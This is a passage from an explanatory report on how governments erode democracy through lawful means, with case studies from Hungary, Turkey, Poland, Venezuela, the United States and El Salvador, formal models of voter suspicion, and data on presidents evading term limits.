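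A court's approval helps a government more if the court sometimes rules against it. Egypt's judges found fraud in hundreds of elections under Mubarak and required judges to supervise the elections of 2000, and the government complied. But the courts largely did not interfere with the emergency laws and the military trials of civilians, on which his control depended most. Judged by the number of rulings against the government, these courts would have seemed independent, and within limits they were. Venezuela's Supreme Tribunal was much easier to recognise as captured because it almost never ruled against the government.

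### Pressure that breaks no right

Scheppele describes a kind of pressure that may never reach a court. Critics of the government lose their jobs, or officials refuse them benefits on a technicality. Inspectors keep visiting a business until its owner sells it to one of the government's allies. Newspapers lose their advertising, and then a government ally buys them. The people affected understand what is happening, but to outsiders it can look like bad luck in a free market.

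Most opponents targeted this way have no right that a court will enforce. Constitutions and human rights treaties prohibit what twentieth-century dictators did, such as torture, censorship and imprisonment without trial. Few guarantee anyone a particular job, a free university place or freedom from inspections, and no newspaper is entitled to advertising.

After 2010 Hungary's government moved state advertising away from critical newspapers. In October 2016 the owner of *Népszabadság*, the leading left-wing daily, suspended publication, citing years of losses. Within weeks it sold the publishing company to a firm linked to Lőrinc Mészáros, a friend of Prime Minister Viktor Orbán. The losses were real, and newspapers in many countries were also losing money, so the closure alone is weak evidence of political pressure.

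The right to go to court may not help opponents much. Most Turkish media companies belong to larger groups whose other businesses need the state's goodwill. In 2009, a few months after Erdoğan had asked the public to boycott the Doğan group's newspapers, the tax authorities fined the group $2.5 billion. The fine eventually fell to about $600 million, but by then the group had been forced to sell two of the country's largest newspapers and its main television station.

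In the summer of 2013, a hotel owned by Koç, Turkey's largest company, sheltered protesters from tear gas. Weeks later the finance ministry raided three of Koç's energy companies to audit them. The ministry called the audits routine, and large companies do get audited. The group lost about $930 million in market value in one day, before the auditors could have reported anything. Because this kind of pressure works by looking like ordinary business trouble, nobody can say how common it is. Scheppele's account identifies the methods well but gives little idea of how widely governments use them.

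### The mayor of Istanbul

Scheppele also wrote in 2018 that autocrats of this type harass their rivals with minor charges but seldom jail them for long. Turkey's treatment of Ekrem İmamoğlu, the mayor of Istanbul, no longer fits that description. Many people consider him the strongest potential challenger to Erdoğan. Istanbul University annulled his degree on 18 March 2025, and police detained him the next day. His party, the Republican People's Party (CHP), had scheduled a vote for that weekend to make him its presidential candidate. He has been in custody since his detention.

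Prosecutors accuse İmamoğlu of corruption, bribery and rigging public tenders. They want a sentence of between 828 and 2,352 years, the total for many alleged offences (Hürriyet Daily News' *İmamoğlu begins 4-day defense in corruption trial*). The trial began in March 2026, and in September a pro-government newspaper reported that he had 435 co-defendants (Daily Sabah's *87th hearing begins in Istanbul municipality corruption case*, 2026). The court has released 63 defendants from pretrial detention. İmamoğlu began his defence in October, denied the charges and called the case political.

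İmamoğlu faces two other trials. In one, he is on trial for espionage with his campaign director, a journalist and a businessman, and prosecutors want him jailed for 15 to 20 years and banned from politics (Hürriyet Daily News, *İmamoğlu stands trial in espionage case*). In the other, he is accused of forging documents connected with his degree, and the next hearing is on 25 December (Hürriyet Daily News, *İmamoğlu faces 3 hearings on same day*, 2026).

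The degree matters because the constitution requires presidential candidates to have completed higher education. In 1990 İmamoğlu transferred to Istanbul University from a university in northern Cyprus, and Istanbul University now says the transfer was irregular. On 25 November 2026 a chamber of the Council of State, Turkey's highest administrative court, unanimously upheld the annulment (Hürriyet Daily News' *Top administrative court upholds annulment of İmamoğlu’s diploma*). According to Son Dakika's *Danıştay, İmamoğlu’nun diplomasının iptali kararını onadı! İşte gerekçesi* (2026), the chamber found that a chain of connected irregular steps amounted to "clear error". Turkish administrative law normally stops an authority from withdrawing a favourable decision after many years, but clear error is an exception.

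İmamoğlu says his diploma was annulled to keep him out of the presidential election. He can still take the annulment to the Constitutional Court, but on 26 November that court rejected his complaint about his long detention, finding by 14 votes to 1 that his rights had not been violated (Bianet's *High courts uphold İmamoğlu’s diploma annulment, find no rights violation in detention* (2026)). It will publish its reasons later.

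In May 2026 a Turkish appeal court annulled the 2023 vote that had made Özgür Özel leader of the CHP, an opposition party, citing irregularities, and reinstated his unpopular predecessor. Özel had led the party to a clear victory over President Erdoğan's AKP in the 2024 local elections. When his predecessor refused to call a new leadership vote, Özel founded the New Party, which took 91 members of parliament and left the CHP with 44. An Associated Press story in the Winnipeg Free Press, *Deposed Turkish opposition leader forms 'New Party' to challenge Erdogan* (2026), reports that the authorities have detained hundreds of mayors and other officials from CHP-run municipalities in two years, mostly over alleged corruption.

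The government insists that the courts are impartial, but that assurance is weaker because the president, his justice minister and parliament have controlled the board that promotes judges since 2017. Still, corruption in awarding large contracts in big cities is common enough that prosecutors would be wrong to ignore credible allegations against a mayor because he is popular. Outsiders can't judge the evidence well until the trial ends.

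The opposition can point to the timing and the choice of defendant, which would be suspicious even if İmamoğlu were guilty. Prosecutors may have a sound case and still have pursued it only because he was a threat. A fair test would be whether they treat similar allegations against AKP-run municipalities the same way. The annulled degree is harder to explain as routine. The university acted 35 years after the transfer and one day before the arrest, and the annulment would bar him from running even if the corruption court acquitted him.

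### The dispute over the United States

Varol argues that established democracies use these methods too, and several of his examples are American. During the civil rights movement, Southern officials sued newspapers and activists for libel, and by 1964 their claims totaled $388 million. The Supreme Court then made it much harder for public officials to win such suits. Alabama also prosecuted Martin Luther King over his tax returns, but a jury acquitted him. Varol concludes that occasional abuse in a democracy should not cause alarm, since the public is likely to notice and punish it. He sees danger in widespread abuse combined with several elections in which power does not change hands, a description that fits the South for much of the twentieth century.

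Aziz Huq, who wrote *How to Lose a Constitutional Democracy* with Tom Ginsburg, thinks the problem is now national. In 2026 he told Gultasli, in *The US Supreme Court Has Created the Conditions for Democratic Backsliding*, that American democracy was eroding "under the cover of law". After the Supreme Court weakened the limits on partisan redistricting, President Trump pressed Republicans in Texas, Florida and other states to redraw their congressional districts in the party's favour. Democratic states redrew theirs in response, and few competitive districts remain. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the court accepted that the president may dismiss almost any official in the executive branch. Huq says prosecutors who fear dismissal are under great pressure to bring cases against people Trump regards as enemies, such as the former FBI director James Comey and New York's attorney general, Letitia James.

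Others see these as ordinary political and legal contests. Both parties draw districts to their own advantage, and California's voters approved their state's new map in a referendum. The argument for letting the president dismiss officials is democratic, because voters elect the president and cannot hold him responsible for people he cannot remove. In November 2025 a federal judge dismissed the cases against Comey and James, ruling that the prosecutor who brought them held her post unlawfully. The presidency also changed parties in 2017, 2021 and 2025, so the country does not meet Varol's description of a system in danger. Huq himself points out that states and localities run American elections, which makes it hard for any president to take control of them.

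Much of the disagreement is about whether these remedies still work. Courts can correct a bad prosecution, but Huq mainly objects to rulings of the highest court, which no other court can correct. Elections are a weaker remedy in the House of Representatives if most districts are safe for one party, but they remain a stronger one for the presidency and the Senate, which do not depend on how states draw House districts.

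## Why is it hard to name the violation?

When Poland's government refused to publish a court judgment, it broke a rule that anyone could find in the constitution. Most other steps in these countries were harder to object to, because critics could explain why a larger court or a sudden tax audit alarmed them but could seldom point to a single rule it broke. This is partly because of how governments combine laws, and partly because citizens can know so little about a leader's aims.

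### Rules copied without their safeguards

Governments accused of abuse often replied that a respected democracy had the same rule, and they were often right. In *The rule of law and the Frankenstate* (2013), Scheppele calls a state built from such rules a Frankenstate, after Frankenstein's monster, which was made from parts of ordinary bodies. Each rule is in force in some country that nobody considers a dictatorship, and the harm comes from combining them.

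Scheppele's usual example combines American and German election rules. American politicians often draw districts to favour their own party, but each state draws its own map, and districts within a state must have nearly equal populations. Germany lets districts differ more in size. *Worst Practices and the Transnational Legal Order* puts the permitted deviation from the average at 25 per cent, and a later essay of hers puts it at 15. Either way, it does little harm there, because the seats parties win from their lists bring each party's total back into line with its share of the vote.

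A hypothetical parliament with ten district seats and ten list seats shows how much that correction matters. A party with 40 per cent of the vote wins five districts on a fair map and seven on a skewed one. Under the German method it is entitled to eight seats in total, so it gets three list seats on the fair map and one on the skewed map. If the list seats instead go to parties separately, in proportion to their votes, the party gets four of them on either map, for a total of nine seats on the fair map and eleven, a majority, on the skewed one.

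A government can copy partisan districting from the United States and unequal districts from Germany, but leave out the American rule that districts have equal populations and the German list seats that restore proportionality. Hungary's government did roughly this in 2011. It drew the whole national map itself, its list seats did not restore proportionality, and winner compensation, an Italian idea, made the result even less proportional.

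Scheppele calls such borrowed rules "worst practices". A good system tolerates them because its other parts make up for them. The Venice Commission recommends that districts differ from the average by no more than 10 per cent, and Germany's Constitutional Court has repeatedly found that the country's election law violated equal suffrage. But a Hungarian official could ask why Hungary should not do what Germany does. Scheppele concedes that the comparison may be accurate for each rule alone. A critic who wants to answer the official has to describe both electoral systems in full, and few people will listen to all of that.

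Copying a rule badly can also be an honest mistake. In the 1990s the judges of Hungary's new Constitutional Court modeled it on the German court. Scheppele (2021), in *On New Autocrats, Imitation and Flattery*, explains that they knew the German court mostly from cases where it had struck down laws, and so thought it more willing to do so than it was. They annulled nearly a third of the laws they reviewed. They meant to strengthen constitutional democracy, though some people still argue that they stunted it. So a missing safeguard can show that a rule is dangerous in its new setting, but it is weak evidence of why someone left the safeguard out.

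### Steps with two plausible purposes

Hungary and Turkey added judges to their constitutional courts while giving individuals a new right to bring complaints there. More complaints require more judges, but adding judges also lets the governing party choose a majority of the court. The law would read the same whichever purpose its drafters had.

Evidence of a law's purpose usually comes from outside its text, such as what Venezuelan judges said about their workload. In Poland, it came when Law and Justice dropped its stricter rules for the Constitutional Tribunal, a year after passing them. Critics who waited for that evidence would have been too late, and those who objected earlier had to guess at the government's motives.

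The violation is even harder to name in a groundwork action, a lawful step that does little harm itself but makes a later power grab possible. In 2021 Brazil's president, Jair Bolsonaro, pushed Congress to amend the constitution to require paper ballots. His opponents said he was preparing to dispute the 2022 election, which he looked likely to lose. His supporters said paper would make people trust the result, and many democracies do vote on paper. Congress rejected the amendment, Bolsonaro lost the election, and in January 2023 his supporters stormed government buildings in the capital. The riot makes his opponents' reading more plausible, but in 2021 they could only predict what he would do.

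Sometimes it is unclear whether the government did anything. In September 2021 six Hungarian opposition parties held primaries to choose joint candidates against Orbán. Four hours into the first day, a flood of automated requests overloaded the servers that counted the votes, and the parties postponed the ballot. Computer experts close to the opposition traced the attack to Chinese sources, and the Hungarian government denied involvement.

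Scheppele suspects that the attack on the primary was a favour to Orbán, whose government had grown close to China's. The suspicion is reasonable, but a motive and a foreign source do not prove that anyone in Budapest asked for the attack. An observer checking whether the government had interfered with the primary would have found nothing to report. Scheppele argues that governments can get round a list of democratic norms by leaving the harmful acts to friendly businessmen or foreign states, so observers should look at what happens to people's ability to choose their rulers.

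### Technical changes and familiar dangers

Many of these laws are dull. To see why lowering judges' retirement age mattered in Hungary, a voter had to know how judges were promoted and who would choose the replacements. Those facts were public, but a voter who didn't know them would see only a rule requiring judges to retire at the same age as everyone else.

Orbán's government usually changed the constitution before acting, and this can hide real breaches too. He declared a state of emergency over migration in 2015 and another over the pandemic in 2020. According to Scheppele, he acted both times as if the constitution's long section on emergencies did not exist, and the Constitutional Court said nothing. In late 2020 parliament amended the constitution to make his actions lawful retroactively. People who watched only for constitutional amendments would have noticed the 2015 breach five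 years late.

Scheppele also thinks that the public watches for the wrong things. People learn about dictatorship mainly from simplified accounts of Hitler and Stalin. In the Hitler account, a leader uses an emergency to suspend rights, sends paramilitaries into the streets, turns on a minority and starts a war. In the Stalin account, a party leader destroys his rivals and then imprisons and kills on a vast scale. Both accounts involve open violence and an all-embracing ideology. A leader who avoids these things does not look like a dictator to most people, especially if the constitutional court, a few opposition newspapers and some weak parties survive.

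This account of public opinion is plausible, but Scheppele supports it with examples, not surveys. It also fits some countries better than others. Turkey's government declared an emergency in 2016 and removed thousands of judges and prosecutors, so Turks watching for the familiar signs could see many of them. Some people also recognise the danger but accept it, because they prefer the leader's policies or dislike his opponents more.

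### Autocrat or ideologue?

Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg (2025), in *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, built a formal model in which citizens who fundamentally oppose authoritarian rule may still help bring it about. In the model, a government passes a reform that could later let it act against the rule of law, and citizens must decide whether to replace the government without knowing the reform's purpose.

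*Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) sets out a simplified version that shows how this works. The government chooses the size of its reform, *r*, from 0 (no change) to 1. A larger reform lets it pursue more radical policies. The government may be an "ideologue", which wants only radical policies, or a "closet autocrat", which also wants the extra power for its own sake. Only the government knows which it is. Voters see the reform and then either keep the government or replace it with a challenger who will leave policy unchanged.

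The voters want some change. Their ideal policy, *b*, lies between 0 and 1, and their loss from any policy is the square of its distance from *b*. If they keep a closet autocrat, they lose a further *r*². Let *a* be the probability that the government is a closet autocrat. Both types push policy as far as the reform allows, so voters who keep the government expect to lose (*r* − *b*)² + *a r*². If they replace it, nothing changes and they lose *b*². Comparing the two, they do better to keep the government as long as

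*r* ≤ 2*b* / (1 + *a*).

Voters tolerate larger reforms when they want more change themselves and when they think closet autocrats are rare. Both closet autocrats and ideologues can work out the largest reform voters will accept. In one equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing strategy alone, both propose that reform. The autocrat goes no further because he would lose office, and the ideologue goes that far because he wants the policies. Voters then learn nothing from the reform about which type of government proposed it.

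With invented values of 0.4 for *b* and 0.3 for *a*, the limit is about 0.62. At that size, voters lose 0.16 if they replace the government. If they keep it, they lose 0.05 with an ideologue and 0.43 with a closet autocrat, which also averages 0.16. Seven times out of ten, they are glad they kept it. The other three times, they lose more than two and a half times what they would have lost with the challenger, and they regret a choice that was reasonable when they made it.

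The Stanford Daily's *‘Voters would not knowingly support an autocrat,’ professor says* (2021) quotes a talk by Monika Nalepa, one of the model's designers. Her claim is only partly true in the simplified version. If voters are certain that the government is autocratic, *a* is 1 and the limit falls to *b*, or 0.4 here. They would still knowingly accept a small increase in its power to get policies they want.

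In other equilibria of the model, voters enforce a limit strict enough to separate closet autocrats from ideologues. But Grillo and colleagues point out that such a limit can also stop a government from adopting the policy that voters want most, so guarding against dishonest reformers can hurt honest ones and their supporters.

Poland's judicial reforms fit the model well. A government that sincerely believed the courts were full of holdovers from communism would have changed how judges were chosen and when they retired, and so would a government that wanted obedient courts. *Transitional justice and authoritarian backsliding* argues that the reforms were consistent with both motives, and finds beliefs among Polish voters that fit the model. The same survey data also support a rival theory by the political scientist Milan Svolik, in which voters recognise an offence against democracy but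 excuse it because they fear the other party more. Better information would help voters who are unsure of the government's motive, but would do little for voters who already recognise the offence and excuse it.

Experiments with Polish voters also support the model. In *Democratic Backsliding in Poland in Light of Rule of Law Accountability*, Chiopris and Nalepa (2024) report that in one experiment, around the 2019 election, people with less exposure to democracy were more willing to re-elect sweeping reformers whose intentions were unclear.

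### How suspicion adds up

An example with invented numbers shows how slowly ambiguous evidence can change a reasonable person's mind. Out of 100 newly elected leaders, 30 are aggrandizers, who want to weaken the checks on their power, and 70 are honest reformers. A citizen who knows nothing else about one of these leaders should put the chance that he is an aggrandizer at 30 per cent.

The leader then passes an ambiguous reform, such as adding judges to a busy court. An aggrandizer does this with probability 0.9 and an honest reformer with probability 0.6, since busy courts do need judges. On average, 27 of the 30 aggrandizers and 42 of the 70 honest reformers pass the reform, so 39 per cent of the leaders who pass it are aggrandizers. An aggrandizer commits a blatant act, such as cancelling an election, with probability 0.5, and an honest reformer does so with probability 0.02. On average,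 15 aggrandizers and 1.4 honest reformers commit one.

| What the citizen has seen | Probability if he is an aggrandizer | Probability if he is honest | Belief that he is an aggrandizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | 30% |
| One ambiguous reform | 0.9 | 0.6 | 39% |
| Two ambiguous reforms | 0.81 | 0.36 | 49% |
| Three ambiguous reforms | 0.729 | 0.216 | 59% |
| One blatant act, and no reforms | 0.5 | 0.02 | 91% |

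After three reforms the citizen has good reason to worry, but the worry would be mistaken four times out of ten. He would have to see eight such reforms to become as confident as one blatant act would make him. By then the courts and the election commission might no longer be able to stop the leader.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that, whether the leader is honest or an aggrandizer, passing the first reform makes him neither more nor less likely to pass the second. Real reforms are seldom independent in this way, so the result can be too high or too low.

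The three reforms may be parts of a single programme, so that any leader who passes one passes them all. The second and third then add no information, and the belief that the leader is an aggrandizer stays at 39 per cent. But honest leaders may rarely have a reason to change the court, the election commission and the prosecutor's office together. If an honest leader who has passed one reform passes each further one with probability 0.3, while an aggrandizer still does so with probability 0.9, the belief rises to 66 per cent after two reforms and 85 per cent after three.

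Much of the argument about a government's record is about whether honest reform would explain all of its measures together. Its defenders say the measures are parts of one programme, while its critics say honest reform would not need all of them at once. Courts that examine one measure at a time don't consider this question, so they may give the pattern too little weight as evidence.

The numbers also hold only if the leader does nothing to hide his type. If aggrandizers copy honest reformers exactly, as they do in the first equilibrium of the Polish model, each reform is equally likely from either type, so belief stays at 30 per cent however many reforms the leader passes.

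People also start from different beliefs. If a supporter begins at 10 per cent and an opponent at 60, three reforms take them to 27 and 84 per cent. They end up slightly further apart, even though they have seen the same evidence and reasoned the same way. After one blatant act the supporter would be at 74 per cent and the opponent at 97, so both would probably want to act. In reality they may also disagree about what the evidence means. *Are Citizens Vigilant of Changing the Balance of Power* describes a Polish experiment in which people saw changes to checks and balances as benign when their own party proposed them and malicious when the other side did.

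### When warnings sound like attacks

Most citizens do not study court statutes, so they rely on newspapers, prosecutors, auditors and research institutes to tell them when something is wrong. *When oversight is contested, citizens are less likely to hold incumbents accountable* (Steimer, 2026) describes a model by the Chicago political scientists Robert Gulotty and Zhaotian Luo of how such warnings can fail even when citizens hear them.

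A leader in the model rarely gets the opportunity to subvert democracy. He can also take a grey action, which looks suspicious but is harmless, or make a small effort to avoid suspicion. Luo's example of a grey action is Donald Trump's wish to add himself to Mount Rushmore. An oversight body sometimes detects a suspicious action, investigates it, and decides whether to criticise the leader. Citizens prefer the leader to his rival, so they will remove him only if they are sure enough that he has subverted democracy. They also know that the oversight body might be malicious, in which case it criticises every suspicious action it finds.

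In one possible outcome, citizens always remove a leader whom the body criticises, so he has good reason to avoid grey actions. Any suspicious action that comes to light must then be real subversion, which honest and malicious bodies alike will criticise. Citizens can therefore act on the warning without knowing whether the body is honest. Subversion can succeed only if it goes undetected, and the leader will try it if he thinks the body is not very good at finding things out.

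If citizens ignore criticism, the leader has no reason to avoid grey actions, and most suspicious actions are harmless. An honest body must then tell the harmful actions from the harmless ones, so it criticises only when its evidence is strong. This makes each honest warning more reliable, which Gulotty and Luo call the caution effect. But a malicious body still criticises everything, so the stricter the honest body is, the more likely it is that a criticism citizens hear came from a malicious body. They call this the fake news effect.

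In another invented example, which combines the two effects, one oversight body in ten is malicious and one suspicious action in ten is real subversion. Citizens who hear a criticism do not know which kind of body made it.

| Honest body's standard of evidence | Suspicious actions it criticises | Its criticisms that are correct | Chance that the critic is malicious | Chance of real subversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
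| Loose | 40% | 24% | 22% | 21% |
| Middling | 10% | 80% | 53% | 43% |
| Very strict | 1% | 99% | 92% | 17% |

With the very strict standard, an honest body is almost never wrong, but it criticizes so rarely that eleven out of twelve criticisms come from malicious bodies, which are right only one time in ten. If citizens would remove the leader only when subversion was more likely than not, they would keep him in all three cases. Without malicious bodies, the middling standard would be enough to persuade them to remove him.

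A small chance that critics are acting out of malice can therefore do a lot of damage, and a leader who calls them partisan is trying to make that chance seem larger. Thailand may be an example. Shortly before the January 2001 election, the anti-corruption commission ruled that Thaksin Shinawatra had failed to declare assets, but he still won by a large margin. He called it an honest mistake, his lawyers called the commission biased, and that August the Constitutional Court acquitted him by eight votes to seven. During Watergate, by contrast, only 17 per cent of respondents to a July 1973 US survey thought the press was just out to get President Nixon.

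The two cases illustrate the model but do not test it, and Nixon's might have ended differently without the tape recordings. Gulotty and Luo also assume that a leader gives up almost nothing by avoiding suspicious acts, which fits the legal changes in this report poorly. It is true of leaving Mount Rushmore alone, but not of declining to enlarge an overloaded court. If voters removed every leader who enlarged a court, they would deter court packing but have slower courts.

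In an earlier model by Michael Miller, which Grillo and colleagues describe, the critic has a more obvious motive. Only the opposition can warn the public, and it takes office if the public rises up, so it is tempted to raise false alarms. Democracy can become less stable when citizens are very ready to defend it, because the opposition then raises false alarms so often that the government may as well attempt a real power grab.

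Professional monitors have no such stake, but they do not always agree. The Varieties of Democracy project, which rates almost every country each year, asks five to ten specialists the same questions about each one. The standard deviation of their answers is typically 20 to 25 per cent of the scale. A government that wants to dismiss a bad rating can usually find an expert who would have given a better one.

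### Alarm and caution

The people who want to defend democracy also disagree about whether it is in danger. According to *Backsliding* (2021), a comparative study by Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman, one of the main causes of democratic decline is that small, incremental abuses divide oppositions. *Alarm or Caution* (Somer and McCoy, 2026), a study published by the Carnegie Endowment, examines this division and uses the term "regime uncertainty" for doubt about whether a government threatens the democratic system or is only carrying out policies its opponents dislike. This doubt splits the government's opponents into three groups.

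| Group | View of the threat | Methods they favour |
|---|---|---|
| Cautioners | Some violations, but no imminent danger | Elections, parliament and the courts, as usual |
| Alarmists | Imminent danger to democracy | Rare measures, from impeachment to general strikes and civil disobedience |
| Strategic alarmists | A real danger, but much of the public does not see it | Normal politics and protest where possible, and rare measures only within institutions |

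All three groups appeared in Turkey before the 2010 referendum. The cautioners judged each amendment separately, decided the good ones outweighed the bad, and voted for the package under the slogan "Insufficient but Yes". The alarmists looked at the AKP's appointments, its rhetoric and its roots in political Islam, and concluded that the judicial amendments might do irreversible harm. Some of them wanted a boycott or a general strike. Some strategic alarmists shared the alarmists' suspicions but voted yes, hoping this would keep the government on an inclusive path.

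In the terms of the worked example, cautioners became only slightly more suspicious with each new reform, while alarmists started with more suspicion and counted the reforms as a pattern. The strategic alarmists knew that most Turks' suspicion was still near its starting point. Later events, such as the abolition of the judges' elections in 2017, supported the alarmists, but nothing in the package could have settled the argument in 2010. The size of a change is a poor guide to whether it endangers democracy. Somer and McCoy compare the 2010 vote with Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, which changed far more at once and divided the country bitterly but did not threaten the democratic system.

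Opponents can hurt themselves by treating a power grab as ordinary politics or by going to the other extreme. Venezuela's opposition parties at first treated Chávez's constituent assembly as ordinary politics and ran against one another for its seats. Within a few years many of his opponents had gone to the other extreme, trying to remove him in 2002 and 2003 through a coup, a general strike and mass protests. They then called his victory in the 2004 recall vote fraudulent, which made it hard to persuade their own supporters to vote in local elections that year. In 2005 they boycotted the legislative elections, which left his party in full control of the National Assembly. In Turkey, where elections had also become less fair, opposition politicians avoided complaining about it in public so that their voters would not give up.

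The same argument took place in the United States in early 2025. The Trump administration was dismissing federal workers, closing agencies Congress had created and refusing to spend money Congress had approved. Senate Democrats could have forced a government shutdown in March, but their leader helped avoid one, angering much of the party. Ten months later, after immigration officers had killed two American citizens, Renee Good and Alex Pretti, in Minneapolis, the Democrats quickly united behind the threat of a partial shutdown. It was easier to recognise an abuse in the killings than in a dispute over spending powers, though the party's alarm had been growing for a year.

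Somer and McCoy find that democracies seldom recover fully from gradual backsliding. Of the 25 countries they count as having gone through it since 1990, only four had returned to their earlier level of democracy. Three of those recoveries, in Poland, Guatemala and Czechia, were less than five years old, which left Sri Lanka's as the only lasting one. Nine countries were still declining. Hungary was among them, and its government lost power the same month. The count depends on expert scores from Varieties of Democracy and on strict cut-offs, and they acknowledge that some other studies are less pessimistic.

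They recommend that defenders of democracy learn the early warning signs from other countries, explain the threat to the public, and admit the past failures that led people to vote for the leader. They also suggest that agreeing on one interpretation of the threat may matter more than finding the right one. Venezuela's experience only partly supports this. Much of the opposition agreed in 2002 that Chávez had to go at once, and the failed coup damaged the opposition's claim to be defending democracy. In 2015 it united again, behind a single set of candidates, and won two thirds of the seats in the National Assembly.

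## Does legal form lower resistance?

The idea of autocratic legalism rests on the claim that a leader meets less resistance when he takes power lawfully than when he takes the same power by breaking the law. Varol and Scheppele both assume something like this, since rulers would otherwise have little reason to prefer slow legal methods to quick illegal ones. The claim is hard to test because there are few cases in which the same power grab was tried both legally and illegally. The best evidence comes from presidents who tried to get around term limits, and from experiments in which researchers described power grabs to thousands of people and varied the details.

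### Presidents who were due to leave

A term limit is one of the few constitutional limits that anyone can check by counting, so a president who stays past his last permitted term without changing the rules commits a clear breach. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley et al., 2020) uses China to show how differently governments treat clear and vague rules. The Chinese government censors critics without amending the constitution's promise of free speech. But when Xi Jinping wanted the option of staying beyond ten years, the Communist Party changed the constitution first, in 2018, with 2,958 of 2,964 delegates in favour.

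The study covers all 234 cases, across 106 countries, in which a presidential term limit was due to take effect between 2000 and August 2018. About a third of the presidents who reached the end of their last permitted term tried to stay, or about half excluding the strongest democracies. In 46 of the 60 attempts, the leader had first come to power through a democratic election.

All sixty of the recent presidents used a method that they could at least describe as constitutional. Earlier research had found nine leaders who simply ignored the constitution between 1870 and 1993, in countries such as Bolivia, Angola and Peru.

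| Main method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Adopt a new constitution and claim that earlier terms no longer count | 5 | 5 |
| Ask the courts to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Install a loyal successor and rule through him | 6 | 2 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 |
| All | 60 | 40 |

Amending the constitution gives a president the strongest legal position, because he then breaks no rule by staying in office. But amendment is also more open to defeat than any other method except relying on a successor to stay loyal. Vladimir Putin succeeded at that with Dmitry Medvedev in 2008, but four of the six presidents who tried it failed.

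The success rates reflect the strength of the presidents as much as how well each method works. All sixteen who proposed to abolish term limits succeeded, while eleven of the fifteen who asked for one more term failed. Presidents strong enough to win abolition presumably asked for it, and weaker ones asked for less. In Rwanda, where Paul Kagame controlled parliament and was popular as far as anyone could tell, 3.6 million of about six million voters signed petitions for him to stay. In 2015, 98.9 per cent of those voting approved an amendment that could keep him in office until 2034.

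The rules for amendment matter too. Togo requires four fifths of parliament, or two thirds and a referendum, which for a time blocked an attempt to restore term limits. *Legalistic autocrats* (2025) examines another difference, whether two chambers vote together or separately, in countries that became democracies from the 1970s onwards. Suppose a president's party holds 150 of 200 seats in the lower house and 20 of 50 in the senate. If the chambers vote as one body, he has 170 of 250 votes, just over two thirds. If each chamber must reach two thirds by itself, the amendment fails in the senate.

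### How lawful attempts failed

Fifteen of the forty amendment attempts failed, although presidents seldom try unless they expect to win. Twelve of the fifteen failed because of resistance the president had not foreseen. In four of those cases the president gave up quickly. In the other eight the president pressed on, often by harassing opponents, and set off serious unrest.

Paraguay's constitution limits presidents to one term. In 2017 President Horacio Cartes sought an amendment to allow re-election. He had majorities in both chambers of Congress and the support of opposition politicians, including a former president, Fernando Lugo, who also wanted to run again. The amendment passed the Senate after Cartes's party changed some of the chamber's procedural rules. Before the other chamber could vote, about 3,000 people protested in the capital. They burned the part of the Congress building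 where the Senate met, and one protester died. Opposition parties, journalists' associations and the Catholic Church joined the campaign against the amendment, and Cartes announced in a letter to the archbishop of Asunción that he was backing down. In Burkina Faso in 2014, protesters set fire to the parliament on the day it was due to vote on letting President Blaise Compaoré run again. He resigned the next day, after 27 years in power.

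Versteeg and colleagues suggest two reasons for such surprises. First, people living under a government they fear may tell pollsters and neighbours that they support it, so a president can misjudge his own popularity, and a small protest can reveal how many others share the grievance. Second, an amendment gives a divided opposition one thing to oppose on a known date, which political scientists call a focal point. Paraguay's liberals, bishops and journalists could all oppose the amendment vote even though they disagreed about many other things.

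The legal route has a drawback that the literature on stealth tends to overlook. A president who amends the constitution avoids breaching it, but he has to announce his plan and put it to a vote. Enlarging a court attracts much less attention. Hungary's prime ministers have no term limit to lift, so its government could make most of its changes without setting such an obvious date for opponents to organize around.

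Courts rarely stopped these presidents. In 2010 Colombia's Constitutional Court prevented the popular Álvaro Uribe from seeking a third term by ruling the proposed amendment unconstitutional, and legal scholars took this as proof that courts could stop such attempts. According to *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, no other national court has done so since 2000. Niger's court tried in 2009, but President Mamadou Tandja dissolved it. In 30 per cent of the successful attempts, courts helped the president, for example by agreeing that a new constitution had restarted the count of terms.

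A court's approval does not always prevent resistance. Bolivian voters narrowly refused in 2016 to let Evo Morales run for a fourth term. The country's constitutional court then ruled that the term limit violated his human rights, and he ran in 2019. He resigned after a disputed count, weeks of protest and a call from the army chief to step down. The ruling had contradicted both the constitution's text and the referendum, which may be why it did so little to protect him.

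### El Salvador

President Nayib Bukele of El Salvador used several of these methods in turn. The constitution barred presidents from serving consecutive terms. In May 2021 a newly elected assembly controlled by his party dismissed and replaced the five judges of the Constitutional Chamber. That September the new judges ruled that he could run again, and in February 2024 he won with about 85 per cent of the vote.

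Until January 2025, two successive assemblies had to approve any amendment to El Salvador's constitution, with an election between them. The assembly then changed the procedure so that a single assembly could adopt and ratify an amendment with three quarters of its votes. This was a groundwork action, since it left the president's powers unchanged. On 31 July 2025 the assembly used the new procedure to abolish the limit on presidential re-election, lengthen the term from five years to six and drop the second round of presidential elections. It passed the amendments in a few hours, by 57 votes to 3. Ana Figueroa, who proposed them, correctly argued that legislators and mayors could already seek re-election without limit.

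There was little resistance in El Salvador, but the case is poor evidence that legal form was the reason. Bukele was extremely popular because gang violence had collapsed under his government. He had also ruled since March 2022 under a state of emergency in which the police had detained more than 80,000 people, so critics had reason to be afraid. Either his popularity or that fear would probably have been enough to prevent large protests.

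### What the choice of method can and cannot prove

Every president in the survey kept to some legal form, so the survey provides no comparison with presidents who did not. This shows that even leaders who control the army and the courts think legal form is worth having. They may want it mainly for their own ministers and generals, or for foreign lenders, rather than to calm the public.

The evidence on what leaders gain by succeeding is clearer. Maboudi, Nadi and Eisenstadt (2021), in *Render unto Caesar Just a Little Bit Longer*, analysed political leaders and constitutions from 1875 to 2015 and found that presidents with authoritarian ambitions who removed term limits increased their time in office by more than 40 per cent. Removing the limits may not account for all of that gain, because a president strong enough to change the constitution would probably have lasted longer than average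 anyway.

### The same goal by different methods

Experiments can make the comparison that the historical record lacks. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different versions of a story. Because the assignment is random, any sizeable difference between the groups' answers must come from the differences between the versions.

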